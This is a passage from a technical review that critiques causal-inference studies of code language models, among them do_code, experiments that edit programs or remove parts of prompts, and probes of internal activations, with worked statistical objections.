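The estimate depends on which functions are in the collection, because the adjustment formula weights them by p(z). Suppose a bug adds 0.3 to cross-entropy in long functions and nothing in short ones. The average effect is 0.15 in a collection that is half long functions, but 0.27 in one that is 90% long. A company whose functions are unusually long should therefore recalculate the average with its own mix of lengths, which it can do only if the researchers report separate effects for long and short functions,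 called conditional average treatment effects. do_code can in principle estimate these, and *DoWhy* supports the calculation through the EconML and CausalML libraries.

Palacio and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind their Java graphs also hold for their Python experiment if the variables that change the size of the effect behave the same way in both. That may be reasonable for the direction of an arrow, such as whether longer functions tend to contain more bugs. The size of an effect is harder to carry over, because the Python collection may contain a different mix of functions and the model may respond differently to bugs in Python.

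## What do_code found, and whether its findings hold

Palacio and colleagues applied do_code in seven case studies, mostly to small models they had trained themselves. They report most often on three models: a recurrent network (RNN), a GRU (an RNN with gates that control what it remembers) and a six-layer GPT-2. The three numbers in each of the first four rows of the table are for these models, in that order.

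| Change | Data | Association | Estimated effect | Conclusion of Palacio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 64,722 Java methods | Distance: 0.73, 0.23, 0.67 | −0.0003, −0.00002, −0.0002 | No causal influence |
| Removing comments | 6,664 Java methods | Distance: 0.18, 0.22, 0.25 | 0.0023, 0.00003, 0.0026 | Estimates not robust |
| Editing names and layout (Type II clones) | 666 Java methods | Correlation: 0.45, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.63, 0.87, 0.56 | Causal influence |
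| Larger edits (Type III clones) | 8,097 Java methods | Correlation: −0.06, 0.14, −0.14 | −0.10, 0.11, −0.27 | No consistent influence |
| Adding layers | CodeSearchNet | Correlation: 0.725 (GPT-2, block tokens) | 0.018 | Confounding |
| Adding units | CodeSearchNet | Correlation: −0.25 at most | −0.000005 (block tokens) | No influence |
| Masking syntax instead of random tokens | 8,299 Python methods | Correlation: −0.42 to 0.00 | −0.17 to −0.03 | Causal influence |

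The outcome is cross-entropy in the first four rows and the next-token probability of a syntax category in the next two. In the last row, it is the similarity between the syntax trees of the predicted and original code.

Several of these conclusions depend on the inference that a strong association with a tiny estimated effect must come from a confounder. The objections to this inference below are based on calculations from the published figures rather than an existing critique of do_code.

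### Bugs: a distance compared with a difference

For bugs, the association is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the cross-entropies of buggy and fixed functions. Because this distance is 0.67 for GPT-2 while the causal effect is −0.0002, Palacio and colleagues conclude that the association is spurious. They suggest that the number of tokens is the confounder.

But the distance responds to any difference between two distributions, while the effect is a difference between two means, in units of cross-entropy. Suppose every fixed function has a cross-entropy of 2, and half the buggy functions have 1 and half have 3. The distributions do not overlap, so the distance is 1, but both means are 2, so the average effect is 0. This would happen even in a perfectly randomised experiment, with no confounding.

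A test for confounding would compare the raw difference in means with the adjusted one. In the earlier function-length example, the difference fell from 0.6 to 0 after adjustment. The tables for the bug study give the adjusted difference but not the raw one.

Bootstrapping can make the contrast even more misleading. If a researcher repeatedly resamples the functions and averages each sample, the means vary far less than the individual functions' cross-entropies. Suppose each group has 32,000 functions, the cross-entropies in each have a standard deviation of 1, and the group means differ by 0.03. The distance between the two groups' distributions of individual cross-entropies is about 0.01, because they overlap almost completely. The bootstrapped means have a standard deviation of only 0.006, so their distributions hardly overlap and the distance is close to 1.

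Palacio and colleagues used bootstrapping for at least one set of distances, which compares the two functions in each pair of Type III clones. They say the order within each pair is arbitrary, so the group of first functions and the group of second functions should be very similar. Yet the distance was 0.8 for the GRU and 1 for a 12-layer GPT-2. They do not state whether they bootstrapped the bug results. However, they plot the individual buggy and fixed functions for the six-layer GPT-2 and describe the points as "equally distributed", which is hard to reconcile with a distance of 0.67 between individual functions.

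If 0.67 and 0.73 are distances between bootstrapped means, they are less impressive than they look. Two means that are two standard errors apart give a distance of about 0.70. With two unrelated samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Buggy and fixed versions of the same function are related, so a paired comparison could measure the gap more precisely, but the distance does not use the pairing.

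It is also unclear which way to read the distances. In the 2023 version of the study, Palacio and colleagues gave a distance of 0.626 between the GRU's predictions of block tokens, such as brackets and semicolons, in buggy and fixed code. The table in the 2024 version gives 0.374, which is 1 minus 0.626, while the text still says 0.626. They changed all the other distances for individual syntax categories in the same way. The largest discrepancy is in the distance between GPT-2's predictions of operators with and without comments, which is 0.998 in the text and 0.002 in the table. Depending on which number is right, removing comments either separated the predictions almost completely or barely changed them.

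The distances for cross-entropy are the same in both versions. If these distances needed the same correction, those for bugs would be 0.27 for the RNN and 0.33 for GPT-2, leaving a weaker association to explain.

### Whether the number of tokens can explain the distance

The number of tokens correlates strongly with GPT-2's cross-entropy on the bug dataset, but token counts hardly differ between buggy and fixed code (a distance of 0.06).

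The number of tokens cannot be the only reason why the cross-entropies of the two groups differ. If it were, a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that the distance between the cross-entropies could not be larger than the distance between the token counts. But the cross-entropies are 0.67 apart, about 11 times the distance of 0.06 between the token counts.

So either Palacio and colleagues calculated the two distances differently, for example by bootstrapping only one of them, or something other than the number of tokens separates the groups. That could be the bugs, or it could be a combination of the other program properties the researchers recorded, although they report small distances for each of those too.

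The estimated average effects of bugs are hard to tell apart from noise, as one would expect if the true effect were close to zero. Replacing the labels with random ones produced a placebo effect of 0.0001 for both the RNN and GPT-2, a third to a half the size of the original estimates. For the GRU, simulating a hidden confounder changed the sign of the effect.

But whether the estimates are "close to zero" depends on their scale, which is unclear. If the sums that Palacio and colleagues call cross-entropy have a standard deviation of 20 bits, the difference between two groups of 32,000 functions has a standard error of about 0.16 bits. Three estimates between −0.0003 and −0.00002 would then all be implausibly close to zero. Matching similar functions would reduce the error, but hardly by a factor of several hundred. Palacio and colleagues may have rescaled the outcome, in which case readers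 need the typical spread of the rescaled values to judge whether 0.0003 is small.

Averaging over the whole function also dilutes a bug's effect. If a bug makes one token in a 100-token function more surprising by 3 bits, the average surprise rises by only 0.03 bits. Palacio and colleagues say their result challenges earlier findings, and the 2023 version cites *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* by Ray and colleagues (2016), who found that buggy code is more surprising to a language model. Ray and colleagues measured individual lines, so both results could be correct. Comparing the surprise at the few tokens around each fix would be a fairer test.

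The models were also weak. On the bug dataset, the average normalised probability was below 0.5 for every syntax category in all three models. GPT-2 did best on block tokens, where its median was 0.09. A model that has trouble predicting a closing bracket in correct code may have little accuracy to lose when the code contains a bug, so these results are a poor guide to how much bugs affect a strong model.

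### Comments: an estimate that changes when nothing relevant does

The estimates of the effect of comments failed the refutation tests, so Palacio and colleagues do not claim to have measured that effect. Adding a random variable to the list of confounders, which should not change the estimates, reduced the RNN's from 0.0023 to 0.0011 and GPT-2's from 0.0026 to 0.0015. It changed the GRU's estimate from 0.00003 to −0.0004.

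They suggest three possible reasons: too little data, a mistake in the causal graph or an unsuitable treatment. In their summary, however, they attribute the instability to hidden confounders. Too little data seems more likely. A random variable contains no information about hidden confounders, but it changes which functions the matching procedure pairs up. If that alone can halve the estimate, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of pairs. The comment dataset is also about a tenth the size of the bug dataset.

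Palacio and colleagues created the uncommented functions by deleting the comments from existing ones, so the study could have used the paired comparison described earlier instead of matching.

They would still have to decide which tokens to count. The model has to predict the tokens in comments too, so deleting comments changes the total even if the model predicts the remaining code exactly as before. The models also read only 300 tokens of each function, so deleting a long comment can let them read code that was previously cut off. Counting only the code tokens that appear in both versions would solve both problems.

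### Layers: probably a real effect

The number of layers in GPT-2 correlated at 0.725 with the probability of block tokens, but do_code estimated an effect of 0.018. Palacio and colleagues describe this effect as close to zero and take it as proof of confounding. They suggest that the size of the methods is responsible.

Method size can't be a confounder here. A confounder has to influence the treatment, which is the number of layers, and the researchers chose that number, so no property of a Java method could have affected it. If they tested every model on the same methods, as is natural in such a comparison, the mix of method sizes was also identical for every number of layers.

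The two numbers are compatible without any confounding. In a simple linear regression, the slope b and the correlation r are related by

b = r · s_Y / s_T

where s_Y and s_T are the standard deviations of the outcome and the treatment. The GPT-2 models had 6, 12 and 24 layers, which have a standard deviation of about 7.5 if each model contributes equally many predictions. A correlation of 0.725 then gives a slope of 0.018 if the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.19. The correlation and the effect would describe the same relationship in different units.

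The category labelled "extra tokens" is another example. The estimated effect of a layer was almost the same in the GRU (0.0146) and GPT-2 (0.0145), but the correlations were 0.092 and 0.606, respectively. By the reasoning of Palacio and colleagues, the GPT-2 result would be badly confounded and the GRU result much less so.

An effect of 0.018 is not small if it is the effect of one layer, as it should be in a linear regression. Going from 6 layers to 24 would then raise the probability of block tokens by 18 × 0.018, or about 0.32. For cross-entropy, GPT-2's effect was −0.0124, which would add up to about −0.22 over the same range. In the 2023 version, Palacio and colleagues called that relationship an "appreciable correlation and causation", even though the effect is smaller in magnitude than the one on block tokens that they dismiss.

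The main weakness of this case study is that it covers only three GPT-2 models and three GRUs with different numbers of layers. The results might differ if someone retrained them from a different random start.

do_code estimated that each additional unit had an effect of −0.000005 on block tokens. The GRUs had 512, 1,024 or 2,048 units, so the effect of a single unit is bound to look tiny. Multiplied by 1,536, the difference between the largest and smallest models, the effect is −0.008. This is still less than one percentage point, so the conclusion that units hardly matter may well be right for these tokens. For most other categories, Palacio and colleagues found no effect or could not calculate one.

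### Clones: two estimates that cannot both be right

Clones are pieces of code that do the same job. Type II clones differ only in details such as names, literal values, types, layout and comments, while Type III clones can also have different statements. The treatment was the number of edits between the two functions in a pair, and the outcome was the difference between their cross-entropies.

The effects for Type II clones are by far the largest in the study, and Palacio and colleagues conclude that this kind of edit causally affects the models. They calculated these effects by adjusting for confounders, and also by using the number of tokens as an instrument.

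| Model | Type II, adjusted | Type II, instrument | Type III, adjusted | Type III, instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.0008 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| GRU | 0.87 | 0.0018 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.0017 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

For Type II clones, the estimates from adjustment are 330 to 830 times as large as those from the instrument. Unless the two sets are in different units, at least one must be badly wrong. Palacio and colleagues mention that the instrument gave "substantially lower" effects, but base their conclusion on the larger ones.

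The smaller estimates aren't necessarily better. In the bug data, the number of tokens correlates strongly with cross-entropy, which supports the earlier doubt about this instrument. Also, according to the text, results from the instrument suggested no effect for Type III clones, but the table gives 0.72 for the GRU, nearly seven times the adjusted estimate.

By the usual reading, the larger estimates failed a refutation test, though Palacio and colleagues describe the results as stable. Simulating a hidden confounder reduced the estimates to 0.30 for the RNN, 0.43 for the GRU and 0.27 for GPT-2, about half their original size. Palacio and colleagues could not run the placebo test or the test that leaves out part of the data because they had only 666 methods.

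A more basic problem is that the outcome's sign depends on the arbitrary order of the two functions in a pair. The outcome is the difference between their cross-entropies, so if one function scores 50 and the other 40, it is 10 or −10 depending on which comes first, but the number of edits is the same. With a random order, positive and negative differences would cancel and the expected effect would be 0. The mixed signs for Type III clones are consistent with this.

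If the outcome is instead the absolute difference, a positive effect is almost guaranteed. Two identical functions have the same cross-entropy, so the difference starts at zero and can only grow as the texts diverge. Palacio and colleagues refer only to "the difference", which could be signed or absolute.

Cross-entropy measures how predictable a text is, and some names are harder to predict than others, so a real effect of style on cross-entropy would not be a fault in the model. Palacio and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model should perform about equally well whatever the programmer's style, but a model that gave `count` and `zq7` equal probability as the name of a counter would be worse. A better test of sensitivity to style would rename a variable and then measure the predictions for the rest of the function, excluding the new name.

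The reporting of the clone results also changed between versions. In 2023, Palacio and colleagues reported an average causal effect of 0.388 for Type II edits on object-oriented tokens, in Pearl's do() notation. In 2024, they reported the same 0.388 as an ordinary correlation. The introduction to the 2024 version refers to clones "in training data", but the clones were only in the test data. The finding is therefore not evidence for or against removing duplicates before training a model.

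### Masked syntax: a real intervention with an unclear meaning

For the remaining case study, Palacio and colleagues used a published version of CodeBERT trained to fill in masked tokens. They masked all the tokens of one syntactic type, such as `if` statements, and had the model fill them in. As a comparison, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens in each function. They then scored the similarity between the syntax trees of the completed code and the original from 0 to 1.

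On the Jaccard index, one measure of similarity, the estimated effect was −0.17 for strings, −0.12 for `if` statements and −0.03 for comparisons. These effects are more plausibly causal than most of the others because the researchers chose which tokens to hide.

It is less clear what the negative effects mean. Palacio and colleagues conclude that masking random tokens had more impact than masking syntax, and that CodeBERT therefore does not fully capture the structure of code. These claims conflict. If masking random tokens does more damage, the model is better at restoring syntax than random tokens, which would suggest that it has learned some structure. If the negative effects instead mean that masking syntax lowered the similarity, the criticism of CodeBERT makes sense, but then masking syntax had the greater impact, contrary to the first claim.

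Even on that second reading, the comparison is slightly biased against the model. Masking an `if` statement hides a continuous stretch of code, whereas randomly masked tokens are scattered and usually have visible neighbours that help the model guess them. Masking random continuous stretches of the same length would separate the effect of syntax from the effect of losing a whole passage.

The similarity measure adds to the difficulty. If the model replaces one variable name with another, the shape of the syntax tree stays the same, but replacing `if` with `while` changes it. A model could therefore make the same number of mistakes in both conditions and still score lower when the masked tokens are structural.

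As a refutation test, repeating the analysis on part of the data should give about the same effect, but the estimate for boolean operators went from −0.15 to 0.005, and most of the others also shrank to nearly zero. Palacio and colleagues report this without treating it as a failure. The column with these estimates may actually contain the results of a placebo test, which should be zero. One of its values is 5.91, an impossible effect on a score that cannot exceed 1, so there is probably at least one misprint.

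This case study also undermines the inference used for bugs and layers, that a gap between a correlation and an effect is a sign of confounding. For the `for` clauses in Python comprehensions, the correlation was −0.42 and the effect −0.05, about an eighth of the size, yet Palacio and colleagues take the results as evidence that there was no confounding. They do not explain how large the gap must be to indicate confounding, and no threshold could work because the two quantities are in different units.

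### Stated limits and a follow-up

Palacio and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of do_code's explanations "heavily relies" on the causal graph. They add that their evidence for the graphs may not apply in new settings, and that functional programming languages, for example, might need different confounders. These warnings are fair, but the objections above would apply even if every graph were correct, because they concern the comparison of associations with effects.

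*Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, presents CausalSE, which adapts do_code to software research in general. To improve the causal graph, CausalSE adds a stage for collecting expert knowledge about possible confounders before the analysis, and another for checking the graph with the help of causal discovery, which looks for causal structure in the data.

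The new study defines confounding as a difference between p(y | t) and p(y | do(t)). This is the right comparison because both terms describe the same outcome in the same units. In its main example, larger prompts to GPT-3 were associated with better generated code, but Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues found no statistically significant effect after adjusting for code properties such as length and complexity. They conclude that these properties, not the prompts, explain the improvement.

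The result for prompts raises the same question as the result for layers, because researchers also choose the prompts. If they tried every prompt on every piece of code, the length of the code could not have influenced which prompt it received. A lack of statistical significance is also not evidence that the effect is zero. For example, an estimated improvement of 0.05 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.12 would not be significant, but the data would be as compatible with an improvement of 0.10 as with none.

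## Experiments that change many programs or prompts on purpose

do_code needs a causal graph because most of its data come from code that people wrote for their own reasons. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by making the change themselves in hundreds of programs and running the model on both versions of each one. No property of a program can then influence whether it has the change, because every program appears with it and without it.

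### What pairs remove, and what they leave open

Suppose a model completes one program correctly in 90% of attempts and a harder one in 30%, and renaming the variables lowers these rates to 80% and 20%. Comparing each program with its own renamed version shows a drop of 10 points in both cases, whereas comparing the renamed easy program with the original hard one would suggest that renaming raises the success rate by 50 points. As with pairs of buggy and fixed functions, the subtraction cancels the influence of everything the two versions share. Pairing also makes the estimate of the average effect more precise. If success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points across programs but the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of only 5, then 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.5 points, compared with 2.8 for two separate groups of 100 programs.

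Pairing each program with its edited version also gives a result for each program. Suppose an edit to 100 programs makes the model fail on 15 that it had solved and solve 5 that it had failed on. Accuracy falls by 10 points, but the outcome changes for 20 programs. Most studies report only one of these numbers.

Comparing original and edited versions in pairs cannot establish which part of the edit mattered. Replacing variable names with random letters removes the hints they gave, but it also makes the text unusual and may split it into more tokens. These changes occur together in every pair, so adding more pairs does not help separate their effects.

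### Testing models on programming concepts

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, built such pairs to test whether models follow control flow (the order in which a program executes its statements) and data flow (how values pass between variables). They started from correct solutions to problems in three Python benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and CodeContests, and made five kinds of change:

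- They flipped an `if`-`else` statement by negating its condition and exchanging its two branches.
- They swapped neighbouring blocks of code that do not depend on each other.
- They broke a def-use chain, which links the assignment of a variable to the later uses of that value. If a program assigns `list1` twice, they gave the variable a new name from the second assignment onwards.
- They replaced variable names with random strings of five characters.
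- They shuffled the existing names among the variables.

None of these changes affects what the program does, and Hooda and colleagues ran the altered solutions to confirm that they still passed their tests. They then cut the original and altered versions at the same place and asked the model to complete them. They cut just after the `if` line for the flipped conditions and removed the last quarter of the program for the other changes.

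In one example, a program adds up the best path through a triangle of numbers. The original condition checks whether the left number is larger, and StarCoder, an open code model, correctly went on to add the left number. In the flipped version, the condition is true when the left number is not larger, so the next line should add the right number, but StarCoder again added the left one.

The mutation effect for a program is 1 if the model's completion passes the tests for only one of the two versions, and 0 if both pass or both fail. Hooda and colleagues averaged this effect over programs for each of ten models from 2023: StarCoder, three sizes of Llama 2, three sizes of Code Llama, two sizes of PaLM 2, and a version of PaLM 2 trained further on code. The table gives the lowest and highest of the ten averages.

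| Change | Pairs: HumanEval and MBPP, CodeContests | Effect: HumanEval and MBPP | Effect: CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variable names | 724, 1,000 | 12–25% | 13–29% |
| Shuffled variable names | 724, 1,000 | 15–29% | 16–25% |
| Flipped `if`-`else` | 103, 1,000 | 16–25% | 26–33% |
| Swapped independent code | 624, 1,000 | 5–13% | 5–13% |
| Broken def-use chain | 22, 277 | 5–22% | 18–34% |

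Hooda and colleagues assigned every change themselves, so these are causal effects of the edits, averaged over programs. They describe the effects as drops in accuracy, but their measure counts new successes as well as new failures. In the example with 15 new failures and 5 new successes, the measure would be 20% if it covered all 100 programs, although accuracy fell by 10 points. Its advantage is that opposite effects cannot cancel out.

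The disadvantage is that random changes don't cancel out either. Hooda and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. That should make repeated completions identical, yet they report averaging over ten completions per problem. If the completions did vary, a model that solves each version of a program half the time would show an average absolute difference of about 18 percentage points between two sets of ten completions, by chance alone. Running the model twice on unaltered programs would have measured this noise.

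Swapping blocks is a rough substitute, because its effect of 5–13% includes any noise. Flipping a condition had a larger effect than swapping blocks for every model on both sets of problems, so chance is unlikely to explain that effect.

### Understanding a concept, or recognising familiar code

Hooda and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully understand control flow and data flow. Their follow-up suggests that familiarity with an operator also matters. In StarCoder's training data, `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` changed the correctness rate by 16.9 points, but replacing `<=` with `>` changed it by only 1.5. `==` is 3.9 times as common as `!=`, and the corresponding changes were 13.2 and 7.4 points. If the only problem were that the model could not follow negated conditions, the changes should be similar in both directions, unless the two groups of programs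 differ in some other way.

Each edit is meant to change as few properties of a program as possible, since no edit can change exactly one. A model may also have seen the benchmarks' published solutions during training, and any edit makes a memorised solution less recognisable. Applying the edits to programs written after the models' training would help separate memory from understanding.

The results for names are easier to interpret. Shuffled names did more damage than random ones in 17 of the 20 comparisons, which suggests that the models use the meaning of names and that a misleading name is worse than a meaningless one. Programmers would probably also find it harder to finish a function where `total` holds a counter. An effect above 0 is therefore evidence that a model uses names, but weak evidence that it fails to understand that names do not affect what a program does.

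The larger models were generally less sensitive to renaming. Hooda and colleagues report a similar trend for control flow, but their CodeContests figures do not support it. The effect of flipping a condition was 27% for the smallest Code Llama and 32% for the largest, and it hardly differed between the sizes of Llama 2. Hooda and colleagues also excluded the problems that each model failed in both versions, so the models' averages cover different problems. A stronger model solves more of the hard problems, so its average includes some that a weaker model's average leaves out.

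The def-use results on HumanEval and MBPP come from only 22 pairs, so an effect of 5% corresponds to about one program. The CodeContests estimates are more informative.

### Removing parts of a prompt

In *CodeSCM*, Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025) applied the same idea to prompts. They split each programming problem into four parts: the English description, the function's name, the rest of its header, and example inputs with their correct outputs. They removed one part at a time from every problem and recorded how far accuracy fell, which they call that part's total effect.

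Each cell below gives the fall in percentage points on HumanEval+ (164 problems) and then on a modified version of MBPP+ (399 problems).

| Part removed | GPT-4 Turbo | WizardCoder 15B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 42.1, 19.1 | 30.5, 13.5 | 33.5, 16.5 |
| Function name | 18.9, 42.9 | 6.1, 4.0 | 11.0, 6.0 |
| Rest of the header | 1.8, 1.3 | 4.3, 2.0 | 0.6, 1.8 |
| Examples | 5.5, 12.3 | 12.2, 5.3 | 6.1, 6.3 |

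Gupta and colleagues list the absence of confounders as an assumption of their method, but this matters less than they suggest because they made the changes themselves and tested each problem with and without the part. The more serious problem is how they removed each part. To remove the header, for instance, they deleted the code but added a sentence with the function's name to the description, so the small effects in the header row may only mean that little information was lost.

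The largest effect in the table is 42.9 points for the function name. Part of it may come from code that the tests could not run, rather than from a misunderstanding of the task. For example, the model may have chosen another function name. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the name with `func`, the mix of errors shifted by about 32 points towards runtime errors, while the share of programs that ran but gave wrong answers fell by about 31 points. When they removed the description, the mix shifted towards wrong answers instead.

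As with the two sorting cues, removing one part at a time understates the importance of information that appears twice. GPT-4 Turbo still solved about 40% of HumanEval+ without the description. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, but many programmers could write `intersperse` from its name and a worked example. Their better evidence is that GPT-4 Turbo used the original function name in 11.5% of the HumanEval+ problems when the prompt called the function only `func`, though it may have guessed some of these names from the description.

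### Edits that should not matter

Gupta and colleagues also edited each part without changing its meaning. They added code that never runs, put a prefix before the description or the function name, and replaced each equality in the examples with two inequalities (`>= 2` and `<= 2` instead of `== 2`). They call the resulting change in accuracy a direct effect and interpret it as a spurious correlation the model has learned.

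The size of these effects depends on the edit. For WizardCoder on the modified MBPP+, replacing equalities with inequalities lowered accuracy by 0.75 points, but rewriting the equalities as double negatives (`assert not a != b`) lowered it by 3.23. Both edits are supposed to measure the direct effect of examples, so it would be safer to report each number as the effect of one particular edit.

The averages also obscure the fact that one edit improved accuracy. Adding code that never runs raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 18.2 points on 55 Java problems, because the model less often invented a class to put its answer in. Gupta and colleagues report an average direct effect of 5.86 points for this edit across four sets of problems, but that figure counts the Java gain as a loss. With the signs restored, the edit improved accuracy by 3.2 points on average, almost entirely because of the Java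 problems.

Even an average with the correct sign does not show how many solutions an edit broke and how many it repaired. Hooda and colleagues' measure counts both without separating them. Both teams could report each count separately from the data they already have.

### Comparing whole prompt designs

An earlier study from the group behind CausalSE, *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues, 2023), presented Galeras, a benchmark for estimating causal effects on code models. It consists of recent Python methods from popular GitHub projects and measurements of each method that researchers can use as confounders.

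They compared three ways of asking ChatGPT to complete 2,926 methods. The control prompt contained a short request and the unfinished code. Prompt A added an instruction to return only code. Prompt B gave the function's name and description along with the code, then a second message asked ChatGPT to remove comments and optimise the result. They measured how similar each completion was to the original code, using the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

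After adjusting for confounders, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues estimated that Prompt A lowered similarity by 5.1 percentage points and Prompt B raised it by 3.3. The unadjusted averages were 0.40 for the control, 0.35 for Prompt A and 0.43 for Prompt B, or differences of −5 and +3 points. The adjustment therefore made almost no difference, as expected if every method was tested with all three prompts.

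Some of the adjustment could even have made the estimates worse, because the variables included two likely mediators, prompt length and output length. Matching on propensity scores also gave unstable results. Its estimate for Prompt B fell from 6.9 points to 3.3 when the researchers added a random variable, while two other methods gave 3.3 throughout. In an experiment like this, subtracting the averages is simpler and needs fewer assumptions.

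Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues attribute the advantage of Prompt B only to the information in the prompt. But Prompt B also used two messages and asked for a different style of code, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. Adding the description to the control prompt and changing nothing else would test their explanation.

The result also depends on the measure used. Prompt B scored slightly lower than the control on BLEU (0.42 against 0.44), which measures overlapping word sequences, but higher on CodeBLEU (0.47 against 0.44), which also compares syntax. Neither measure checks whether the code works.

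### From rephrased prompts to causal graphs

In *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-based Code Generation*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried to find out why one wording works better than another. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite programming problems under 12 instructions, such as making the text shorter or more formal, or writing as a student. GPT-Neo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 then solved the problems. For each of 6,000 data points, Ji and colleagues measured 255 linguistic features of the text and 10 properties of the generated code, including its pass rate and its similarity to a reference solution.

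They used an algorithm to learn a causal graph from these data, with arrows from the instructions to the linguistic features and from those features to the code. They then estimated average effects with double machine learning. This method predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the confounders, subtracts the predictions from the actual values, and looks for a relationship between the two sets of remainders.

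Ji and colleagues assigned the rewriting instructions but only observed the linguistic features. The effect of asking for a shorter text was therefore tested by intervention, but the claim that it works by reducing the variety of words depends on the learned graph. Many of the features are related, so the algorithm could easily identify the wrong one as the cause. For GPT-Neo, the variety of determiners (words such as "the" and "each") explained an effect more often than any other feature. Ji and colleagues find this surprising and suggest that the model is overfitted, but a mistake in the graph would produce the same result.

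They checked the graphs by testing how well the graphs predicted the properties of the code, and most predictions were good, with R² often above 0.8. But a graph can predict well and still be wrong about causes, as an example earlier in their paper shows. In that example, the difficulty of a problem influences both the prompt and the code. A formula that uses only difficulty predicts the code perfectly but wrongly implies that the prompt has no effect.

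The results differed between the three models, so an average would not describe any of them well. The instruction to shorten the text had its largest effect on syntax errors for GPT-Neo, on similarity to the reference for GPT-3.5-Turbo and on the pass rate for GPT-4.

Ji and colleagues advise programmers to avoid longer or more formal prompts, mainly because such prompts made code from the two newer models less similar to the reference solutions. In their small pilot study, however, longer rewrites raised the pass rate by 0.95 percentage points and formal ones by 0.61, while shorter ones lowered it by 0.29. These differences are small, but they go against the advice, and programmers usually care more about passing tests than about matching a reference.

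The pilot also had a control in which the model rewrote the problem without any instruction about style. This raised the stability of the generated code by 0.029, more than half the 0.053 increase from shorter rewrites. Some of the apparent effect of brevity may therefore come from rewriting itself.

### Code smells

A code smell is a pattern that makes code harder to maintain, such as a badly chosen name or an import in the middle of a function. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) compares model-written code with human-written code and finds that mostly the same types of smell are common in both. The largest increases in model-written code are in incomplete code, inconsistent naming and redundancy. Because the comparison is observational, a developer cannot use it to determine which setting of the model to change.

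In *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code*, Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2025) estimated how four treatments affect smells in generated code: prompt type, model architecture, model size, and the strategy for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. They found that prompt type and architecture had the strongest influence, and that changing the prompt could reduce the tendency to produce smells.

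The outcome is a score that averages the next-token probabilities over the tokens of a code smell. Velasco and colleagues interpret a score of at least 0.5 as a sign that the model is likely to produce the smell. But the average can be high even if the model rarely starts writing the smell. Suppose a model starts an import inside a function with probability 0.1, then gives each of the next five tokens a probability of 0.9. The score is 0.77, but the model would write this import only about 6% of the time. Counting smells in the generated code would test more directly whether a new prompt helps.

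Velasco and colleagues assigned the prompts and the strategies for selecting tokens. The effect of architecture is harder to interpret, because existing models with different architectures usually differ in their training data too. The researchers also adjusted for the code's length, syntax and vocabulary. If these were measured on the generated code, they may also be mediators, since a prompt that asks for simple code may reduce code smells by making the code shorter. The estimates are averages over programs.

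Before estimating these effects, Velasco and colleagues checked whether their score stays stable when code is rewritten without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming a variable. They made several versions of each snippet but planned to compare them with a one-way analysis of variance, which doesn't account for versions coming from the same snippet. Suppose renaming lowers every score by 0.02, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across snippets. With 100 snippets, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.03 in this analysis, so the drop would probably go undetected, whereas a paired comparison would easily detect it.

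### Training models to ignore misleading features

If a model makes mistakes because it relies on a misleading feature, training it to ignore that feature should reduce those mistakes. *A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a method called CausalCode. The method adds altered programs to the training data to break the link between superficial features and the correct answer, and it trains the model to represent a program the same way before and after it is altered. The paper reports that, on four tasks, CausalCode made CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT more robust to adversarial attacks than the best existing methods did.

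*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) describes a similar approach for models that look for security bugs. Its causally trained detectors did better than the ordinary versions on programs whose variable names, library function calls, or both had been altered.

Both studies assign the training method and report average performance on test programs. The improvement is good evidence that the training helps models handle these alterations, but weaker evidence for the causal explanation. A model trained on renamed programs may do better on renamed programs simply because they are familiar. It would be useful to train another model on the same altered programs without the rest of the causal method, then test both models on a kind of edit that neither had seen.

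Models can also be tested without artificial edits by running them on code from a new project. *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models* (2022) finds that models rely on tokens that happen to correlate with a particular answer in one project, and that discouraging this reliance improves results on other projects without lowering accuracy on familiar ones. Preserving accuracy matters because a feature can mislead in one program and help in another. A detector that ignored all names would be unaffected by renaming, but it would also miss the hint in a name such as `unchecked_input`.

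## Interventions on the model's internal activations

Renaming a variable and rerunning the model can show that a prediction depends on the name, but not which part of the network uses it. To find that out, researchers study the model's internal activations. They can read information from the activations with a probe, but to test whether the model uses that information, they have to overwrite some of the activations and see whether the prediction changes.

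### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a program from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could run the model on 10,000 programs, record the activations at every variable, and train a probe to predict whether the variable holds a number or a string. If the probe is accurate on new programs, the activations contain information about types.

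The model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Suppose a variable's type affects two activations, A and B, but later layers use only A. A probe can then predict the type from B, although changing B would not change the output.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they predict from brain recordings what a person is seeing or about to do. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions such predictions support. Without further assumptions, a feature that helps the classifier may have no causal role, and a feature that doesn't help may have one. Both cases are easy to construct for a code model:

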